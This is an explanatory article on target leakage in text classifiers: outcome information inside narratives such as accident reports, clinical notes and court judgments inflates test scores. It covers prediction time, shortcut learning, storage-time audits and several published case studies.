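# Target leakage from outcome descriptions in text classifiers

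## What it means for a classifier to read the outcome

A text classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to assign labels to text. Researchers in medicine, workplace safety and law train classifiers on narratives, which are free-text accounts of an event or case, such as an accident report, a clinical note or the facts section of a judgment. The label is often the outcome, such as how severe an injury was, whether the patient died or which side won. However, people usually write these narratives after the outcome and include it in the text. A classifier can then score well by finding the words that reveal the outcome, but fail in real use, when it has only the circumstances that came before the outcome. This fault is usually called target leakage, where the target is whatever the classifier has to predict.

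Take an invented accident report:

> A worker was cutting a steel pipe above head height with an angle grinder. He was not wearing a face shield. The disc shattered. A fragment struck his left eye. An ambulance took him to hospital. He lost the sight in the eye.

The label is "severe injury". Suppose the classifier has to warn a foreman, before the cut starts, how severe an accident on that job would likely be. Only the first two sentences, which say that the pipe is overhead and the man has no face shield, describe anything the foreman could know by then. The loss of sight states the outcome explicitly. The ambulance implies it, since people rarely call one for a minor injury, and the fragment in the eye nearly does too. The shattered disc reveals less about severity, but the classifier still can't use it because the warning has to come before the disc shatters.

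Whether a sentence leaks the outcome depends on the prediction time, the moment when the model would have to give its answer in real use. A dispatcher who takes the emergency call may well hear about the disc and the fragment, so a classifier that helps the dispatcher can use both, but it still cannot use the loss of sight.

### The test of legitimacy

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard definition of leakage as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available to the modeller. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a benchmark of how much different leaks inflate scores, restates this as information that would not legitimately be available at prediction time. By this test, a feature, meaning any piece of input the model uses, is legitimate only if it would be available when the model has to predict.

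The best-known failures come from medicine. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study that predicted hypertension from data that included the patient's use of anti-hypertensive drugs. A doctor seeing a new patient would not have that information, and if the patient is already on the drugs, there is nothing left to predict. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for machine-learning-based science, cites a sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic that used antibiotics as a feature. Antibiotics, like the ambulance in the accident report, are a response to the outcome the model is supposed to predict, which is why both predict it well.

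The test is easier to apply to tables than to text. A drug record has its own column, which an analyst can drop, but a narrative is a single field that mixes legitimate and illegitimate material. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes leakage-checking software for the R language, gives "a later event summary" as an example of a variable from the future. An accident report is such a summary, except that part of it describes what happened before the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan allow a researcher to justify a whole group of features with one argument, which is reasonable for features such as a person's location history. This doesn't work for a narrative, because the same argument would have to cover both the missing face shield and the lost eye, so the analyst has to assess each passage separately.

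*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) divides factual claims into nine classes for a related problem, backtesting, in which researchers ask a language model to "predict" past events as if from an earlier date. A claim that states the target outcome always counts as leaked, by definition of the task. Consequences of the outcome form a separate class. The sentence about the lost sight is of the first kind, while a sentence about the worker's disability pension would be of the second, though it would reveal nearly as much without mentioning an eye.

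### Other leaks that need other cures

"Data leakage" covers a good deal more than this. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types in three groups:

| Group | What goes wrong | In a collection of accident reports |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | The model meets test material during training | Two copies of one report, one in each set |
| Illegitimate features | The input contains a stand-in for the outcome | "He lost the sight in the eye" |
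| Test data from the wrong distribution | The test cases differ from those the claim concerns | Testing on one region's reports and claiming success everywhere |

Target leakage from outcome descriptions falls in the middle row. Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide that row into subtypes, because judging whether a feature is legitimate requires domain knowledge and depends on the problem.

People most easily confuse leakage from outcome descriptions with leakage from duplicates, since both inflate the test score. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) classifies duplicates as "test-to-train leakage", together with related samples, such as twins whose brain scans end up on opposite sides of the split. Keeping copies and relatives on the same side fixes that leak, but every report can still state the outcome even if the collection has no duplicates.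 Someone auditing a classifier has to check for both problems, because deleting the outcome sentences doesn't remove the duplicates either.

The bottom row also partly describes this problem. A foreman would use the classifier on descriptions of jobs that have not gone wrong yet, and finished accident reports are a poor sample of those. In this view, the test set is as much at fault as the features. A common remedy for problems in this row is to train on older cases and test on newer ones, but that does not help here by itself because newer accident reports also include their outcomes.

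Kapoor and Narayanan's survey found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list at Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The entry for law, a field that works almost entirely from text, records pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers. Illegitimate features come first among these pitfalls, but the entry groups them with two other kinds of leakage, so at most 156 of the papers have the fault discussed here. Leakage can also reverse a finding. When Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil war, they found errors in exactly the four that had reported complex models beating logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. One of the four had used proxies for the target. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantively better.

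### Why training finds the outcome sentence

Leakage is a property of the data, because the revealing sentence is there whether or not a model uses it. When a model learns to rely on that sentence, this is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as real use.

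The definition of a shortcut comes from narrowing down the possible rules, and the same steps apply to the accident reports. Some rules do not fit the training data, such as predicting "severe" whenever the word "worker" appears. Others fit only the training data, such as memorising report numbers. The shortcut is a rule that looks for lost eyes and amputations. It fits the training reports and new reports of the same kind, but fails on a job that has not started. The intended rule, which weighs the overhead work and the missing shield, would still work for that job.

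Leakage and shortcuts overlap but are not the same. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate. The token is available at prediction time, so it meets the timing requirement of the legitimacy test, but it is still a shortcut, and the detector failed at new hospitals.

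The way a model is trained explains why it would rely on the outcome sentence when the text also describes the circumstances. Most classifiers learn by reducing cross-entropy, which for one report is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. In the simplest case, the model has one weight for each phrase. Let *q* be its predicted probability of "severe", and *y* be 1 for a severe case and 0 for a minor one. Training on a report then changes the weight of every phrase in it by an amount proportional to *y* − *q*.

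Suppose training starts with *q* = 0.5 everywhere. "Lost the sight" occurs in 100 reports, all severe, and each raises its weight by 0.5, for a total of 50. "No face shield" also occurs in 100 reports, but the 60 severe ones raise its weight by 30 and the 40 minor ones lower it by 20, for a net gain of 10. The outcome phrase gains weight five times as fast because it predicts severity more consistently. Once it has raised *q* to 0.99 on the reports that contain it, the error on each is 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was at the start, and those reports add almost nothing more to the weight of "no face shield".

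Large neural networks are more complicated than this, but they show the same tendency. Geirhos and colleagues point out that discriminative training only requires a network to tell the classes apart, so it can rely on any feature that is sufficient for that. Cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimisation method, also favours simple functions. They add that more data seldom helps, because shortcut opportunities rarely disappear as a dataset grows. Additional accident reports, for example, would still end by describing the outcome.

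### Why a random test misses it

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to train on part of the data and test on a randomly chosen remainder. This exposes a model that has memorised report numbers, but not one that relies on mentions of lost eyes, because the held-out reports come from the same files and contain the same kinds of sentence. Cross-validation, which repeats the test with different random splits, has the same limitation.

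Geirhos and colleagues show the problem with a toy network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have classified the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position, and it used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Test scores on pictures with the original layout could not have shown which of the three rules it was using. For narratives, the equivalent of moving the shapes is to remove the outcome from the text or to use text written before the outcome occurred.

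### Two causal directions

Some sentences in the report describe circumstances that contributed to the injury, and others describe its consequences. Overhead cutting without a face shield helped cause the injury, which then led to the ambulance and the closing sentence. A model that estimates the probability of the label given the text can learn from either kind of sentence, and the training objective has no term that favors one over the other.

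*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) drew attention to this difference and noted that learning problems need not involve predicting effects from causes. Predicting a cause from its effect is common and often harmless. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) gives the example of handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, that intention produces the image, and the classifier infers the intention from the image. This kind of prediction is a fault in the foreman's case only because the effect does not exist yet when the model has to make its prediction.

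In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) suggest a rule of thumb for language tasks that whichever of the text and label came first is usually the cause, provided that people produced the second from the first. Sentiment classification therefore predicts a cause from its effect, because a reviewer's opinion causes the review, while summarisation predicts an effect from its cause, because an article causes its summary. With accident reports, the direction depends on how the label was produced. If the hospital recorded the injury and the investigator wrote it up later, the outcome caused the text. If a clerk read the finished report and ticked "severe injury", the text caused the label in Jin and colleagues' sense, largely through the sentence about the lost eye. That sentence reveals the label in both cases, so a dataset can contain leakage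 even when the text caused the label.

"Cause" here means only a preceding circumstance. Removing the leaked sentences leaves a model with inputs that came before the outcome, but those inputs need not have produced it. "Steel pipe" might predict severe injuries because steel is common on large industrial sites with heavier machinery, in which case switching to plastic pipe would not prevent them. Jin and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which changing the cause would change the effect, and a classifier's score cannot establish that. A model that passes the legitimacy test may therefore be fit to warn the foreman without showing which precaution would work.

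### When the outcome is the thing to read

Some classifiers should read the outcome. If a safety agency wants to sort its archive by severity, the best evidence is the last sentence of each report, which states the outcome, and hiding it would make the sorting less accurate. This task is outcome classification. It differs from outcome forecasting, which must use only text written before anyone knew the result.

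*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a clear case, a filter built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced a physical injury to a character. The filter was meant to catch sentences like "A fragment struck his left eye". A version that ignored descriptions of injury and relied on mentions of power tools would be useless.

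The filter's results also show why one score is rarely enough. The test set held 100,033 snippets, of which 2,447 described an injury. The final classifier missed two of those and wrongly flagged 24.5% of the harmless ones. Recall, the share of true cases that the classifier finds, was 99.9%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are true, was only about 9%, because the wrongly flagged snippets far outnumbered the injuries. The low precision was acceptable because the filter could discard a harmless sentence and get another.

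F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the classes, so rare and common classes count equally. This filter's macro-F1 is about 0.52. A program that labeled every snippet harmless would score 0.49, and its accuracy would be 97.6%, compared with the filter's 76%. Kapoor and Narayanan warn against using accuracy on imbalanced data for this reason. Here, only recall distinguishes the filter from that program.

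The other common measures use the model's probabilities or scores before a cut-off is set. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is now the predicted probability of the outcome and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if not; lower is better. For an accident that did cause severe injury, a model that is given the full report and predicts a 98% chance of severe injury scores 0.0004. If it is given only the first two sentences and predicts 10%, it scores 0.81.

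A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match frequencies, so about one in ten of the cases it gives 10% should turn out severe. The 10% answer may therefore have been right for those two sentences. If one in ten accidents that begin this way ends in severe injury, a perfect forecaster would also have said 10% and scored the same 0.81 on this worker.

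## Choosing the question and fixing the moment of prediction

The sentence about the lost eye can be evidence for one classifier and a leak for another, so anyone building or judging a classifier has to decide its purpose before cleaning any text. People use narratives to code past events, to learn which circumstances precede harm, and to forecast, and the text a classifier may use depends on which of these it is for.

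### Three jobs for one archive

Coding means putting a finished event into categories, and insurers do a lot of it. In *Actuarial Applications of Natural Language Processing Using Transformers*, Troxler and Schelldorfer (2023) work with about 7,000 descriptions of car accidents, averaging 400 words, and one of the labels is whether anyone was hurt. They mention text that helps an insurer send a claim to the right department or decide how much money to set aside for it. Since coding is outcome classification, the classifier may use the whole narrative. Predicting the final cost of a claim from the first phone call, however, is forecasting.

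A safety researcher who wants to learn which circumstances precede harm may use text written after the accident, since that is often all she has, but only the passages about the time before it. In the angle grinder report, those passages describe the overhead pipe and the missing face shield. She ends up with a list of circumstances to investigate, rather than a prediction that someone must act on for a particular job.

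An analyst who doesn't look far enough back can miss early causes. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, give the discovery of Lyme disease as an example. The illness runs from a tick bite to a ring-shaped rash to arthritis, but the researchers who described it in 1976 studied only patients who already had arthritis. They recognised the rash as a warning sign but missed the earlier bite. Accident reports that begin a few minutes before the injury could similarly omit a bad decision made during planning.

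A forecaster may use only pre-outcome text that already exists at prediction time. A witness statement taken on the afternoon of the accident, before the doctors know whether the eye will recover, is pre-outcome text, but the foreman can't use it because it is written after the foreman has to make the prediction.

Patterns in old records can mislead when used to advise on a new case. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) discusses a 1997 model of pneumonia deaths. Its builders had data on how patients fared with the usual hospital care, but they wanted to know who could safely go home. They explicitly assumed that low-risk patients would fare similarly in either place. This was wrong for patients with asthma, who survived more often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals were more likely to send them straight to intensive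 care. At home they would have been in much greater danger. Later writers blamed machine learning, but Lasko and colleagues argue that the mistake was using a model of outcomes under hospital care to answer a different question, who could safely go home.

The foreman could make the same mistake without any leak. Suppose the site always posts a second worker to watch overhead cutting, and this tends to keep injuries minor. A model would correctly learn that overhead cutting goes with minor injuries. If the foreman then sent the second worker elsewhere because the model predicted minor injuries, he would be removing the precaution that keeps them minor.

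### The legal version

Researchers who work on court decisions have argued about these distinctions more than most. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, separate three tasks:

- **Outcome identification** finds the verdict in the full text of a published judgment. A keyword search is often enough.
- **Outcome-based categorisation** sorts judgments by their outcome. Researchers usually take out the verdict and references to it first.
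- **Outcome forecasting** predicts a future decision from text that was available before it.

Identification and categorisation are both forms of outcome classification. Categorisation can also help people learn which circumstances go with which verdict, as long as nobody presents it as a forecast.

Researchers disagree about whether categorisation can stand in for forecasting. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, call it a practical way to simulate forecasting and note that nobody had proved that the facts in a judgment give away the verdict. They paid 41 final-year students to read the facts sections of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights and decide whether the court had found a violation of the right to a fair trial. The students were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, and the law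 students did not do significantly better than the computer scientists. So any clues in those sections are hard for a person to see, but a classifier could still use them, because it can learn habits of wording from thousands of judgments that no student would notice.

*The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), which covers cases from the UK Employment Tribunal, takes a similar view to Mumford and colleagues. It uses the word "prediction" because its input keeps only facts and claims and deliberately leaves out explicit information about the outcome. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) instead use the criterion of whether the text was written before or after the decision. They also found forecasting much harder than classification on the same cases. The date is the better criterion because anyone can check it, whereas a text written after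 the decision may contain hints of the outcome that no one can rule out.

Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, applied a test of this kind to 171 papers on predicting court decisions, published between 2014 and August 2023. Only 12 of them, about 7%, used data suitable for the task, and only 7 of those 12 worked from text. Another three used private data, so Medvedeva and McBride could not tell whether it was suitable. The remaining 156 used unsuitable data, the same number as in the law entry of Princeton University's list.

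Most of the papers took the facts section of a finished judgment as input. A lawyer advising a client before the hearing does not have that text, because the court has not written it yet. Many papers report accuracy or F1 above 90%, while the 12 with suitable data report accuracies between 56% and 79%. The two groups cover different courts and questions, so the gap between them does not measure leakage, but the high scores still do not show how well anyone can predict a court's decisions.

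### From the user to the list of fields

Medvedeva and McBride recommend that researchers first consider who would use the system, for what purpose, and at what stage of proceedings. Systems for the same court can need quite different inputs. Someone deciding whether to apply to the European Court of Human Rights has their own account of events and the rulings of domestic courts, probably not in English. If the court takes the application further, it may send the government a summary of the facts. The applicant can then use that summary when deciding whether to settle, but a model for people who have not yet applied cannot use it.

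The prediction time also has to fall before the decision the model is supposed to improve, because a prediction can be free of future information and still come too late to help. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) warns that the common "no time machine rule" against using future information is not enough for clinical models. Lasko and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Fever and a racing heart can appear in the record before anyone formally labels the case, but by then the sepsis may be obvious to the doctor.

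Once the builder has fixed the prediction time, the next step is to list every text field with its author and the time the system stored it, then strike out any field stored after the prediction time. The list below covers an invented file on the grinder accident. The foreman wants a warning at 09:00, before the job starts. At 10:25, when the emergency call ends, the dispatcher has to decide which crew to send.

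| Text field | Author | Stored | Foreman, 09:00 | Dispatcher, 10:25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job plan: "cut steel pipe above head height" | Site planner | Day before, 16:10 | Use | Exclude, no access |
| Paper checklist dated 08:40: "no face shield" | Worker | Same day, 17:30, as a scan | Exclude | Exclude |
| Call notes: "disc shattered, fragment in left eye" | Dispatcher | Same day, 10:24 | Exclude | Use |
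| Hospital letter: "sight lost" | Eye surgeon | Four days later | Exclude | Exclude |
| Accident report: the full narrative | Safety officer | Two weeks later | Exclude | Exclude |

An early date alone does not make a field available. The job plan existed long before the emergency call, but the dispatcher can't open it. The foreman may be holding the checklist at 09:00, but a model that reads the site's database won't have it until the evening. If the missing face shield matters, the site could have workers type in the checklist before they start.

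The builder leaves out the whole accident report, including the two opening sentences about the pipe and the shield. Those sentences describe the morning, but the safety officer wrote them two weeks later, knowing about the eye injury. Ideally, the builder gets the same information from the job plan. If the archive holds only finished reports, the builder can still train and test on their opening sentences, but this is outcome classification with the description of the outcome removed, and nobody should present its score as a forecasting score.

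For some fields, it is necessary to ask whoever maintains the data what the values represent. Medvedeva and McBride mention a model of construction disputes that used the value of the claim. That input is fine if it is the sum the claimant first asked for, but not if it is the sum that emerged during the proceedings. They also describe a system for fair-trial cases that requires its user to answer questions only a judge can settle with authority. A user who has to guess part of the decision to get a prediction does not really have the input.

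The exclusions are strictest for the test set. Medvedeva and McBride say finished judgments might be useful as extra training material, as long as the test uses only text from before the decision. A model trained on outcome sentences may come to rely on them, but the test will at least reveal this.

### Diagnosis codes from after the death

A recent hospital study shows what happens when researchers skip the list. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted which patients would die in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay. American hospitals use these standard codes for billing, and staff finalise them only after the patient has left. Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest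 and dies. A prediction made early in the stay could draw only on the abdominal pain, but the finished record also has codes for the appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest.

The data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients, and 8,417 admissions (2.0%) ended in death. Ramadan and colleagues deliberately left out vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. They trained three common kinds of model on the earlier admissions and tested them on later ones, with no patient in both sets. The AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for a random forest (the last two combine many decision trees). Published models that used far more information about the same hospital's patients had done worse.

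Among the most influential codes in the logistic regression, the code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, the one for brain death by 113 and the one for palliative care by 98. Brain death restates the outcome, and palliative care is often a response to the expectation of it. The random forest ranked palliative care first, and XGBoost ranked a do-not-resuscitate order first. XGBoost also ranked a code for a superficial injury to the cornea 17th, which an analyst looking only for words about dying would have missed. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record a scratched eye when the patient has nothing worse to worry about, so the code could signal that the patient is stable.

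Ramadan and colleagues then checked how common the practice is. They reviewed studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor MIMIC-III, starting with those cited most per year, until they had 100 that built prediction models. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the same hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against this.

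Ramadan and colleagues did not train a comparison model on only the codes that doctors would have known at admission, such as long-standing diabetes, so the study doesn't show how much of the 0.976 comes from leakage. They also did not rerun the 37 studies to see how far the scores would fall. They suspect that private hospital data are at least as bad, but say they have no evidence.

The same problem arises with text because trained staff in MIMIC-IV assign these codes after reading the signed notes. A code for brain death is therefore normally based on a passage in which a doctor records brain death, and a text classifier that gets the passage has the same unfair advantage as a model that gets the code. The AUROC for codes cannot be assumed to hold for text. Text is easier to handle in one way, because each note can have its own storage time, while MIMIC-IV has only the final set of codes.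 A builder can keep the notes from the first day and drop the discharge summary.

### Storage time and the availability statement

Dates and flags in hospital records don't always show what was known at the time. A diagnosis code, for instance, can carry a flag to show that the patient already had the condition on admission. Keeping only the flagged codes can still leak later information, because the official instructions tell staff to assign the flag after they have assigned the code. Other timestamps record when something happened, but staff may have documented it hours later.

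Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to use storage time, the moment when the record system saved the information. A deployed model can read only what the system holds, so storage time shows what the model would have had available. They suggest laying out a patient's record as a timeline in storage order and reviewing it with clinicians and the people who run the database. With text, developers also have to check which version the archive kept. If a doctor saved a note on Monday and rewrote it on Friday, an archive that kept Monday's date with Friday's words would pass a check of storage times but still leak later information.

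A note's storage time can also make it look more recent than it is. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) point out in *From Sentiment to Signal* that a note available at 16:00 may describe what a doctor thought at 09:00, and that doctors often copy old text forward. This can make the model's information out of date, but it doesn't reveal the outcome.

Papers should also include what Ramadan and colleagues call a variable availability statement. It names the source of each class of input, states the assumptions about timing, and explains how they fit the intended use. For the foreman's classifier it could read:

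The model gives its prediction at 09:00, before work starts. Its only text input is the job plan, which the site planner writes and the permit system stores by 16:10 the day before. The training and test data contain the version stored at that time, without later edits. The foreman's software can read the permit system directly.

A reader can check every sentence of this statement against the site's records. The statement would also make a bad choice easy to see, because an author who had used the accident report would have to state that the safety officer filed it two weeks after the injury.

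### When the time window leaks

Even correct storage times do not prevent leakage if the outcome determines where the record stops. Lasko and colleagues describe a common design for predicting sepsis. Researchers take the record from admission to onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the whole stay for the others, who have no onset.

Suppose two patients arrive on Monday. One develops sepsis on Thursday, and the other never develops it and goes home the following Monday. If each patient's window of notes ends at sepsis or discharge, the first patient's notes stop in the middle of an illness, while the second's continue until she is off the ventilator and her family is coming to collect her. A classifier can separate the two by looking for mentions of going home, or just by counting notes. Checking storage times would not reveal the problem, because every note was stored before its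 patient's window closed. But a doctor making a prediction on Thursday morning would have no notes about a later discharge.

Epidemiologists have met this problem without machine learning. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a case in which statins, a type of cholesterol drug, appeared to protect against lung cancer. The researchers had counted statin use up to the diagnosis for people with cancer, but over a longer period for people without it, who therefore had more time to take the drug. The usual remedy is to pair each person without cancer with a patient and end both records on the date of the patient's diagnosis. In the sepsis example, both records would end on Thursday.

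Matching the dates removes the difference in length, but the researchers are still counting back from an event whose date nobody knows in advance. Yuan and colleagues tested how this affects predictions of childbirth, which they chose as an extreme case. They trained models on one month of insurance records from three months before delivery, or before a matched date for the comparison group. The models did well on test records selected the same way, because by then the records contain a lot of pregnancy care. Yuan and colleagues then gave the models everyone's January records and asked who would give birth that year. Performance fell sharply, because many women who would deliver in the autumn were only just pregnant or not yet pregnant. Models trained on January records performed somewhere in between. The neural network did better than logistic regression on the artificial test but worse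 on the realistic one.

The solution is to set the prediction time by something known at that time, such as 08:00 every morning or 24 hours after admission. For intensive care, Martin-Loeches and Cai specify a prediction time *t* and a horizon *h*, for example 6 or 12 hours, and ask whether the patient deteriorates between *t* and *t* + *h*, using only data available at *t*. The same rule applies to patients who will deteriorate and those who will not, and the evaluation is repeated at several points during the stay.

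### Dropping the last day or two

As an easy check on hospital notes, Martin-Loeches and Cai also propose rerunning the evaluation without the final 24 hours of each admission, then without the final 48, and reporting these scores next to the original one. The last notes before a death often mention comfort care, limits on treatment, family meetings or bereavement support. The staff have usually made their decision by then, so a model that picks up this language has learned about the decision. Notes before a discharge also contain language that reveals the outcome, and some of it remains even after a correct timestamp filter.

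If excluding the last day lowers the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80, the model depended heavily on that day, but the drop alone isn't enough to tell how much of this was leakage. The real signs of deterioration are also strongest on a patient's last day, and excluding it removes them along with the mentions of comfort care. Martin-Loeches and Cai acknowledge this drawback. They propose using the shortened runs to bound the contribution of such language, while keeping the full analysis as the main one. They consider it more precise to remove passages about decisions already made from the notes, though this takes much more work. Their article is a proposal and reports no results from either method.

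Patients who stayed less than two days drop out of the 48-hour run, so a fair comparison uses only the admissions that remain in all three runs. The check also counts backwards from the end of the stay, which nobody on the ward knows in advance. It is useful for diagnosing a finished model, but the cutoff for the model's own inputs still has to be a point that someone could identify at the time.

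## How the outcome gets into a narrative

The foreman's job plan cannot include the injury, because the planner writes it the day before. Leakage is harder to avoid for a builder who has only finished reports, because the outcome can enter a narrative in several ways and deleting a sentence removes only some of them. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to remove, with phrases that might appear in the file on the grinder accident.

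| Route | Example | What removing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome stated outright | "He lost the sight in the eye." | Deleting the statement |
| Consequences and responses | "An ambulance took him to hospital." | Deleting everything that followed from the injury |
| Plans that anticipate the outcome | "Find a replacement pipe fitter until June." | Reading for intentions as well as events |
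| Titles, form fields and length | "Eye injury, grinder, Bay 4" | Dropping fields and hiding how long the report is |
| Questions from someone who suspects the answer | "Can he see anything with that eye?" | Dropping the questions, and perhaps the answers |
| Facts chosen or framed in hindsight | "He was not wearing a face shield." | More than any deletion can do |

### Statements, responses and plans

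An outright statement of the outcome is the easiest to find, because anyone who knows the label knows roughly which words to look for. Those words depend on the label. "Left eye" states the outcome for a classifier that predicts the injured body part, but only hints at it for one that predicts severity.

Descriptions of the response to an incident are harder to find because they need not mention the injury. People usually respond in proportion to the harm, so the transport, the treatment and the scale of the investigation all indicate severity. For example, "The regulator closed the site for two days" suggests serious harm without using a medical word. Mild responses are as informative as drastic ones. "He rinsed the eye and went back to work" makes a severe injury very unlikely, but a search for alarming words would miss it.

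Plans are often written down before the outcome occurs, so filtering text by date doesn't remove them. For example, the hospital note "bed booked at the rehabilitation unit from Thursday" strongly indicates the day of discharge. A manager forecasting how many beds will be free on Thursday can properly use this note. It doesn't help a doctor decide whether the patient is fit to leave, because the booking records a colleague's answer to that same question.

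### Titles, form fields and length

A title sums up the event, so it tends to name the outcome. Dropping the title is easy, but coded fields elsewhere on the form can contain the same information. Medvedeva and colleagues describe an example in which Branting and colleagues tried to predict whether a bar association would investigate a complaint against an American lawyer or close it. The text of the complaint gave a weighted F1 (an average in which larger classes count for more) of at most 0.52. Adding details such as the lawyer's history raised it only to 0.55, but codes that intake staff assigned later in the process raised it to 0.70. A model that runs after intake may use those codes, although they already contain part of an official's assessment.

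A report's length can reveal the outcome even if its words don't. *Automatically Learning Construction Injury Precursors from Text* (Baker, Hallowell and Tixier, 2019) mentions that longer documents, such as root cause analyses, are commonly available for accidents of medium or higher severity. A classifier that receives both short and long reports could learn to associate length with severity. Cutting every report off at 200 words would only partly hide the difference in length, since a 40-word report would still be shorter than a truncated one.

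### The construction reports

Baker and colleagues set out to study injury precursors, not leakage. Precursors are conditions and behaviour that someone could observe before an accident. The researchers planned to find them by training classifiers and examining which words the classifiers relied on. They had more than 90,000 incident reports from a company in the oil and gas sector, written by hundreds of people on five continents between the early 2000s and 2018. About a quarter of the reports were machine translations into English.

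Each report had at least one of four text fields: a title, a full description, details of the physical surroundings, and the root cause. The models read whatever fields were there and predicted four outcomes, each with its own training and test set. Baker and colleagues held out a random tenth of the reports for testing, and compared three kinds of model:

- **A support vector machine** gives a weight to each word or phrase of up to three words, after reducing the influence of words that occur everywhere.
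- **A convolutional network** scans short runs of words and keeps the strongest match for each pattern it has learned.
- **A hierarchical attention network** reads words in order and learns how much weight to give each word and each sentence.

The table shows F1 scores out of 100. The first three score columns are averages over the classes, and the last two show the best score any model reached on the easiest and hardest classes.

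| Outcome | Support vector machine | Convolutional | Attention | Easiest class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body part | 86.3 | 84.4 | 87.0 | Eye, 97.0 | Hand, 82.0 |
| Injury type | 82.3 | 78.2 | 80.0 | Foreign body, 95.5 | Pain, 66.2 |
| Severity | 82.9 | Training failed | 80.1 | First aid, 95.1 | Medical treatment or restricted work, 70.7 |
| Incident type | 71.6 | 63.3 | 69.0 | Protective equipment, 79.7 | Rules, 61.8 |

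Random guessing averaged 44.3 on severity and between 15 and 22 on the other outcomes. Baker and colleagues used the test set to decide when to stop training the two networks, an unrelated leak that may have slightly inflated the networks' scores.

The fragments the models relied on explain much of this. Of the convolutional network's ten most predictive fragments for eye injuries, eight contain the word "eye", such as "object in the eye" and "his eye". The other two are pieces of the phrase "1st aid: foreign body". A report that contains "1st aid: foreign body in the eye" gives the severity, the injury type and the body part, which are three of the four labels.

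By contrast, the fragments for "access", which covers obstructed or unsafe routes, include "trip hazard" and "blocked by", and those for "rules" include "speeding in car park" and "smoking in". A supervisor could have seen these things before anyone was hurt, so they are the precursors Baker and colleagues were looking for.

The support vector machine's ten strongest phrases for each class were almost entirely about outcomes, and precursors appeared only further down the list. Baker and colleagues suggest that this simple model beat the neural networks on most outcomes partly because it was better at finding the "solutions" in the text. They write that the models tend to "cheat" because report writers had often included the outcome.

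The score for eye injuries therefore shows mainly that reports of eye injuries mention the eye. The attention network found 262 of the 271 in the test set and raised only seven false alarms, which would be excellent for sorting an archive. Baker and colleagues also consider using the models in the field, where a worker would type in a description of the job. That description would not mention an injured eye, and the study does not show how well the models would do without such a mention. A search for the word "eye" would have been a more informative baseline than random guessing, and might have scored close to 97 by itself.

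The gap between 97 for eyes and 62 for rules does not measure the size of the leak. Eye injuries also have distinctive precursors, such as grinding, welding and dust. Some classes are hard for reasons unrelated to leakage, since "pain" is vague and a report about a finger will often mention the hand. Separating these explanations would require training the same model on the same reports with and without the outcome text, which Baker and colleagues did not do.

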